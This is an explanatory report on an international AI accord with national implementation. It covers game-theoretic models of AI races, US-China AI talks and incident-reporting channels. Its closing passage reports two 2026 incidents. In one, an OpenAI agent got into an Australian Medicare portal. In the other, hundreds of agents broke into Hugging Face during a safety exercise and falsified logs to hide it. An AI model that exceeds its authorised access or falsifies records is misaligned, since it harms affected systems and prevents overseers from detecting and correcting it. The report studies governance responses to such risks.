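# A Common International AI Accord with National Implementation: Obstacles, Precedents and Prospects

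## What a common accord with national implementation would be

An international accord on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between states on common rules for the technology. It can be a binding treaty or a public promise between governments. Under national implementation, each state's own authorities apply the agreed rules to the companies on its territory.

An accord could have only two rules: companies that build the world's most capable AI models must test them for dangerous abilities before release and report serious incidents afterwards. A company in San Francisco would owe both duties to an American authority, a company in Hangzhou to a Chinese one, and a company in Paris to a French or European one. No foreign inspector would visit any of them. If the American authority learned that a model had broken into computers abroad, it would pass the report to its counterparts,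 which would respond under their own laws. An article on the legal site Just Security proposes something close to the second rule, in which a group that includes the United States, the European Union, India and China would exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border.

A common accord with national implementation is called a networked accord. Linked national authorities carry out common rules, with a small central body or none. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version with a central body. States would set up an International AI Organization, which would certify states and leave them to supervise companies. Each state would write the agreed minimum standards into law and have its own regulator enforce them, and the organisation would check whether it had done so. Certified states would ban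 imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. The organisation might require these bans as a condition of certification, so that a state could not quietly decline to enforce them.

Trager and colleagues took the pattern from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. In those fields, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), international bodies monitor whether jurisdictions adopt the recommended regulations, and in some cases whether they enforce them. The arrangement appeals to a state with leading laboratories because it keeps foreigners out of them, but everyone else has to trust that state's government to be strict with its national champions.

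The scope of the rules is a separate choice. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding states only on extreme risks that cross borders, meaning loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would add voluntary technical cooperation and leave everything else to each country. Its model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and kept the rest of banking regulation national. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends a framework agreement with annexes, which would also leave national sovereignty intact.

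Some writers use "network" more loosely. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend the existing spread of forums, standards bodies and expert groups against consolidation. They argue that a single structure would move too slowly for the technology and could fail at a single point, while many overlapping efforts are natural experiments, some of which will fail. That argument is good for principles and research but weaker for a rule against releasing dangerous models, because one failure may be enough to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A networked accord therefore adds a common obligation, which Kerry and colleagues do not ask for.

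It also needs authorities able to implement it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed confidential channels, but most governments would need to build new arrangements under the two-rule accord above.

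### The three alternatives

A world agency with its own inspectors would take enforcement out of national hands, and each state would lose control over who enters its most valuable laboratories. Kerry and colleagues name UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI among those who have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The nearest equivalent for AI would find and inspect large data centres. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Twenty-two political leaders asked UN members that September to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but left its details to later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight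 of frontier AI models* (2026).

Separate national rules are roughly what the world has now. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction in its sample addresses the same four functions in similar terms, but that they differ in nearly everything else. A quarter of the legal instruments govern a single sector. A financial supervisor, for example, can impose AI duties on banks without new legislation, but it cannot regulate anyone outside its sector, and an AI failure that produces no suspicious transaction, data breach or outage may trigger no duty. Separate rules set no common minimum, so people everywhere depend on the weakest law under which a company can release a model.

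Voluntary promises by companies are the quickest to obtain. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The pact carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* pointed out. Companies may still comply because of pressure from customers and investors or the risk to their reputation, the motives listed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But no one can force a company that changes its mind to keep a voluntary promise. Brookings' *G7 should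 accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes the same criticism of the shared standards that AI executives offered to the G7 group of wealthy democracies in June.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Trager and colleagues add that the models must be capable enough to pose risks to public safety. The World Internet Conference also includes specialised models, robots and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Both exclude military AI, as would most of the accords under discussion.

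Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A regulator can estimate the compute of a training run before anyone knows what the model can do, so compute is a convenient trigger for legal duties, but a crude one, because models trained with equal compute can differ in capability. The World Internet Conference sets no fixed compute threshold, while ICT4Peace would combine compute with capability. Of the seventeen middle-power jurisdictions that define the models they regulate, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. A model could easily be covered by one country's law but not by its neighbour's.

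The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. Copies then run on machines that the developer does not control. A national authority can require tests before publication, but it has little ability to recall copies afterwards.

Export controls are national restrictions on selling a technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. The main example in AI is restrictions on chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his government would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

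A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation whose membership extends beyond the European Union, adopted one on AI in 2024. A political commitment is a public promise between governments without legal force. It usually needs no vote in parliament, so governments can conclude it in weeks and drop it just as fast. The France-led declaration of November 2026 is a political commitment. Governments and companies promised better incident reporting and independent evaluations, but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). When Canada signed, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what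 can it do?*).

Fragmentation is a vaguer word, and people use it for at least three troubles:

- **Diverging laws.** Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* points to incompatible rules in the EU, China, US states and dozens of other countries. Its subject is the use of AI in places like banks and hospitals, where local rules make sense. The argument does not carry over easily to the release of a frontier model.
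- **Rival blocs.** GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes technology suppliers splitting into camps that no longer share standards, though it also sees the major powers beginning to agree about catastrophic risks. On 16 November 2026 the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chains, as The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reported.
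- **Competing forums.** In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement for a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, while the US-led Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership, had 24 signatories, by the count of Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

An accord could accommodate differences in national law, because countries could adopt different laws above a common minimum. Rival blocs are a bigger problem, because each could conclude its own accord while the most dangerous competition continued between them.

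### Where the developers, chips and data centres are

The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies from these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models (UN News, 2026). Developers elsewhere include Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, but a chart by Dror Poleg, drawn from a database of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind frontier models.

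The 75% and 15% figures are probably out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, gives nearly the same shares for May 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Other measures give slightly different shares but the same ranking. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% when measured by electrical power, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the EU at less than 5%.

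The supply of chips depends on a few other places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Chipmakers rely on one Dutch supplier, ASML, for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host the kind needed for advanced AI development. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. This complicates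 having each authority police its own territory, because the machines may be in one country while the company that controls them answers to another country's authorities.

### Whose consent an accord needs

A state's consent is indispensable if its refusal alone would defeat the purpose of the accord. The United States easily meets that test, because without it most frontier models would fall outside both rules in the example above. China meets it too, because its companies are the main competitors of the American ones, and a rule that bound only one side would give that side a reason to leave. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but this is still far from an agreement on common rules.

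Taiwan and the Netherlands have leverage because they can slow the supply of chips or the machines that make them. The European Union has leverage because it can attach conditions to access to its market. These governments can make staying outside an accord less attractive, but they cannot write American or Chinese law. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", capable states other than the two leaders, could build frontier models. Since the EU's share of compute is below 5%, this would probably require a very large investment programme before it gave them bargaining power.

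Most countries mainly use AI rather than develop it. Many developing countries depend on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt" (UN News, 2026). An accord could begin without these countries but would benefit from their joining later, because incidents will occur on their territory and a developer that disliked the rules might look for a country without any. Trager and colleagues suggest that the central body could monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the means, so joining would require little of them.

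These positions can change. Kerry and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, rivalled leading American models on some tests despite US chip controls. If developers in other countries learn to use open models as effectively, more states will be able to defeat an accord by refusing to join it.

### Main dates, 2023 to 2026

Kerry and colleagues and Tanner and colleagues record the first four of these events, and press reports the rest.

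- **November 2023:** 28 countries, China among them, sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- **May 2024:** A second summit, in Seoul, produces a declaration that China does not join.
- **November 2024:** Governments announce a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.
- **July 2026:** The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
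- **21 September 2026:** 22 political leaders call for control of frontier AI, without the United States, China, Britain or France.
- **Late September 2026:** Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agree on an AI safety channel.
- **9 November 2026:** France announces a joint declaration by governments and seven AI companies.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

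## Why states that fear the same risk may still not agree

Two governments can both believe that an uncontrolled AI system might kill their own citizens, prefer that nobody builds one, and still urge their companies to hurry. Whether each government does so depends on how much it expects to gain by racing while the other holds back, and on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back.

### Two games with different answers

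Suppose that states A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraining frontier AI development and racing. Each state values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 1 and restraining alone at 0. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. So A should race whatever B does, B should reason the same way, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would restrain itself.

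Now suppose that an unsafe system harms its maker too, so that racing alone is worth only 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Two restrained states now have no reason to start racing, since a state that did so alone would see its payoff drop from 3 to 2. But two racing states have no reason to stop either, because the first to stop would drop from 1 to 0. A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint yields 3p on average, while racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above 1/2.

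Much of the disagreement about whether an AI accord is possible concerns whether states face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue for the stag hunt because they think states that understand the risks of a race will prefer cooperation to a lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a prisoner's dilemma. He values survival at 1 and control of the technology at a further 4, sets development costs at 0.8, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if one state races. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, against 2.5 for mutual restraint. If the chance of catastrophe from a lone racer were above 34% and his other values stayed the same, racing alone would be worth less than mutual restraint and the game would become a stag hunt.

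*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models when a moratorium would serve both states' self-interest, uses a much lower figure of 15% for the catastrophic risk of racing in its 2026 text. All these figures are assumptions. Gan admits that he has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and control, and a government that valued control more highly would tolerate a larger risk before deciding not to race.

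### When the game repeats

States deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state shows restraint as long as the other always has, and races forever after a single breach. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to this one. A state that keeps the bargain gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that breaks it gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when d is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

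Most governments could probably be that patient. But if racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the required weight rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9. And if a lead is decisive, meaning that the state that gains it can never be caught or resisted, the threat deters nobody because there is no next round in which the loser could carry it out.

The threat to resume racing also assumes that the victim would notice a breach, which is a problem of verification, and that it would want to race in response. Leaders who believe a race is very dangerous are less tempted to cheat, but they may also be less willing to punish cheating by racing. In the scenario that Gan borrows for part of his paper, an all-out race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a state that had kept its promise would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, and a rival that knew this could cheat without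 fearing a response. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

### Self-protection and relative position

A state unsure of its rival will want some insurance, such as more data centres or a larger military AI programme. The rival sees the build-up and cannot tell whether it is insurance. In this security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, one country's effort to protect itself provokes a response that leaves both worse off. Jervis thought the dilemma most severe where attack is easier than defence and where preparations for the two look alike. AI meets the second condition, because the same model can find a software flaw for the engineer who will repair it and for the hacker who will exploit it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,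 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is also hard to count. Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

In the stag hunt, the security dilemma works through p, the probability that one state assigns to the other's restraint. If the steps Washington takes as insurance convince Beijing that American restraint is less than 50% likely, Beijing should race, although it would prefer that neither side did. Slowing down alone to prove good intentions is also risky. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that did so might fall behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint requires mutual assurance.

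Concern for relative gains makes agreement harder still. Realist scholars of international relations argue that a state cares about its position compared with rivals as well as its own welfare, because a partner that gains more now may become a stronger enemy later. In the stag hunt, suppose each state adds to its own payoff k times its lead over the other, or subtracts k times its deficit. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, because neither leads, but racing alone rises from 2 to 2 + 2k and restraining alone falls from 0 to −2k. The confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint before restraining itself rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + k. A state that values each point of lead at a quarter of a point of its own welfare must therefore be 75% sure that its rival will show restraint. Once k passes 1/2, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though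 the technology has not changed.

### A model of cutting corners

Besides stopping or racing flat out, real programmes can race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

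A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions when μ is small.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is x × s × e/μ. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, and with n equal teams the expected loss from this is x/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), so every team chooses that safety level. If the result is above 1, every team is fully safe.

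Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. The results for a few values are as follows.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
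| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually raise the danger because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by gambling on low safety. Higher enmity raises it because losing is worse for each team. The danger also depends on what teams know about each other. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, it is mostly the weak ones that gamble. The winner is then very risky only if every team is weak, which is unlikely if skill matters a lot. Under those conditions, extra teams can reduce the danger because one of them is likely to be strong.

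The third row gives a reason to doubt that rivals should withhold information from each other, since full openness is safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower. Complete ignorance looks safest in every row, but it isn't possible for governments that can see their own laboratories.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and allow for luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. When states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The first effect is larger except where decisiveness is high, so openness generally reduces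 risk. This favors an accord built on sharing information, provided that a small lead in AI does not decide who wins.

A race may be more dangerous when a hostile state is slightly behind than when it is level with the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not cut corners on safety. One that is highly hostile and only a little behind may do so because it has no other way to win, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. An accord that kept such a laggard in second place would need to give it some reason to accept that position.

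A race cannot slow down by itself in either of these models, but it can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper analyses two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm's technology runs ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone) is for both to race. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. In between, either can be an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. Firms that keep their technology level with safety do better than firms that race ahead from that point once the danger exceeds the extra growth in profits from racing. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best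 models for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Applying results about firms to states requires care, because states can tax, conscript and use military force, which firms cannot do.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on their opponents' earlier moves. Both of the study's preregistered predictions failed. Behaviour did not differ significantly between a maximum risk of 0.6 and one of 0.9, and participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The result about position was not one of the preregistered predictions, so it is only suggestive,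 and heads of government may behave differently from volunteers. Still, the lack of a significant response to higher risk gives some reason to doubt that leaders will slow down as the danger grows.

### Do the assumptions fit the United States and China?

Some American leaders talk as though the first state to build a superhuman system would win for good, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build one. Rendall and colleagues collect reasons to doubt that such a lead would last. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, a state that fell behind could still catch up, and the threat to resume racing would keep some force. But the threat would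 fail if leaders believed a lead would be decisive, even if they were wrong.

Seeking a lead can also be defended on safety grounds. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and then use part of its lead to make the technology safe. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since a bigger lead lets the winner choose more safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before the United States won the race, and that an American government would actually use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. The model also leaves out the possibility of an attack.

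The stag hunt applies only if leaders believe that their own AI system might turn on them or escape their control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more, but Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A single sceptical state can prevent cooperation. If state A has stag-hunt payoffs but state B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, B will race whatever A does. A can work this out, so it races too.

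The tables treat the United States as a single actor, but it is a government, several companies and the people who lobby on their behalf. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development, and the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written that it was important to accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. The government has meanwhile loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A state whose policy shifts like this can hardly follow a strict strategy of restraint and retaliation.

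National implementation can solve part of the problem, because a government can impose the same safety rule on all its companies so that none gains by ignoring it. Nobody can do the same for governments. National implementation also makes a breach harder to interpret, because a rival state has to judge whether it was state policy or one company's decision.

**The distance between the competitors.** Gan adopts a 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leader is four to eight months ahead of the follower. He describes these roles generically, but the pause he tests is between the United States and China. The estimate is a judgement made for a worked example, not a measurement of Chinese models.

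A state that is six months behind may also need more than six months to catch up. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind would need twelve months to reach a leader that had stopped advancing, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Gan's model implies the 81% figure, which nobody has measured. A follower that started at the same speed but relied entirely on its own research would need only six months. The difference matters for an accord because Washington would have about twice as long to respond to Chinese cheating in the first case as in the second.

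Tests of AI capability are imprecise, as Rendall and colleagues stress, and even with better tests, outsiders could still usually examine only the models a company has released, which may not include its best work. The gap in compute, five to one by the UN panel's figures, is also much wider than a lead of a few months suggests. That lead could grow if compute becomes more important, or shrink if copying remains easy.

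### Does race talk produce the race?

Some critics think this analysis wrongly assumes that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation if officials fear China. Rendall and colleagues add that AI development still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. China may feel compelled to start racing if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way.

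In the prisoner's dilemma, speeches do not change a state's incentives, because racing is the better choice whatever it believes about its rival. A lack of public signs is also weak evidence against the existence of a programme that a government would have every reason to hide. But the critics have a strong point in the stag hunt. If talk lowers Beijing's confidence in American restraint from 60% to 40%, that confidence falls below the threshold and racing becomes the sensible choice, even though neither the technology nor anyone's preferences have changed.

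Confidence is much easier to destroy this way than to restore, since a state that planned to race would also speak in favour of restraint. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of an AI system, so a state that shares such research gives up little and signals an interest in cooperation. But safer technology can encourage bolder use. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, states sometimes respond to a safety improvement by deploying a technology they would otherwise not have used, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

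## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have promised to talk about AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep people involved in some military decisions. These promises may give each government a little more confidence in the other, which matters in a stag hunt, but nothing the two countries have agreed so far limits what AI either may build or how fast.

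### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials then met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. Each government published its own account, and neither reported a concrete result. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens the meeting to "setting up the table". In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) link the meeting's failure to the choice of delegates and recommend sending senior officials with genuine technical experts.

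Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement on AI before Biden left office. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of either state, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also left open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice on which a human would act.

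The talks resumed under Donald Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. This time trade negotiators took charge. Analysts at Fudan University thought this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. They expected the talks to lean towards subjects like export controls. But MacCarthy and Schonander advised both sides to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and to exchange technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems without negotiating anything.

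China's Ministry of Commerce said the first session of the AI dialogue was part of the trade consultations held in New York and Washington on 20–23 September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It said Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would establish the dialogue (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The same negotiators therefore handle AI safety and trade issues such as tariffs and soybeans, and the outcomes are to some extent linked.

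### One agreement, two texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with separate American and Chinese lists of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government issued its list through the state news agency, Xinhua, as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two lists' passages on AI are nearly identical, apart from these points.

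| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The countries "established" them | The sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

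The dates hardly matter, because the Commerce Ministry later gave the deadline as the end of November. Both texts also refer to a "next" exchange, which fits the ministry's account of a September session better than press reports that the November round was the first.

The two sides also disagree over the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", and that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". Trump uses the term for AI in general, so for now the two names probably refer to the same channel. But in ordinary English a superintelligence is far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident with a mediocre model could argue that it was not an "SI incident".

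Each list also contains a military item missing from the other. The Chinese list includes a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces as soon as possible, and the American list includes Trump's call for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China. Neither list defines an incident, sets a time limit for reporting one or names an office to receive the report. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out at once that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

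### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as first describing human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first wording would rule out a drone choosing its own target in a border skirmish, but the second might not.

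No text settles which he meant. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, and Bessent is its only public source. Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His call covers more than military AI, but it is one president's statement of what the two countries should do. The Chinese account also included a joint pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is quite possible that Xi agreed to what Bessent described, but if a Chinese general later denied it, Washington would have no written record to cite, as it does for the 2024 sentence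 on nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Press accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen describe their remarks on AI but no such exchange between officials. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The ministry would probably have publicised the AI dialogue too if it had taken place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the promised "exchange" as the presidents'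 own meeting. Under that interpretation the governments met the deadline, but there is no public evidence that they held a working session.

### The incident channel, step by step

The United States and China have agreed that there should be a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. As of 17 November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese computer system without being told to, the company would have to notice and tell the American government before any warning could be sent. Officials there would then have to judge the incident serious enough to report and send a message. For the warning to help, someone in Beijing would have to receive it, believe it and act on it.

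An incident from 2026 shows how much depends on companies detecting and reporting problems promptly. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. The Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least 10 days after OpenAI learned of it. A hotline would not have shortened either delay. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The World Internet Conference found that few countries have stable arrangements of that kind.

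In the second incident, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents broke in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

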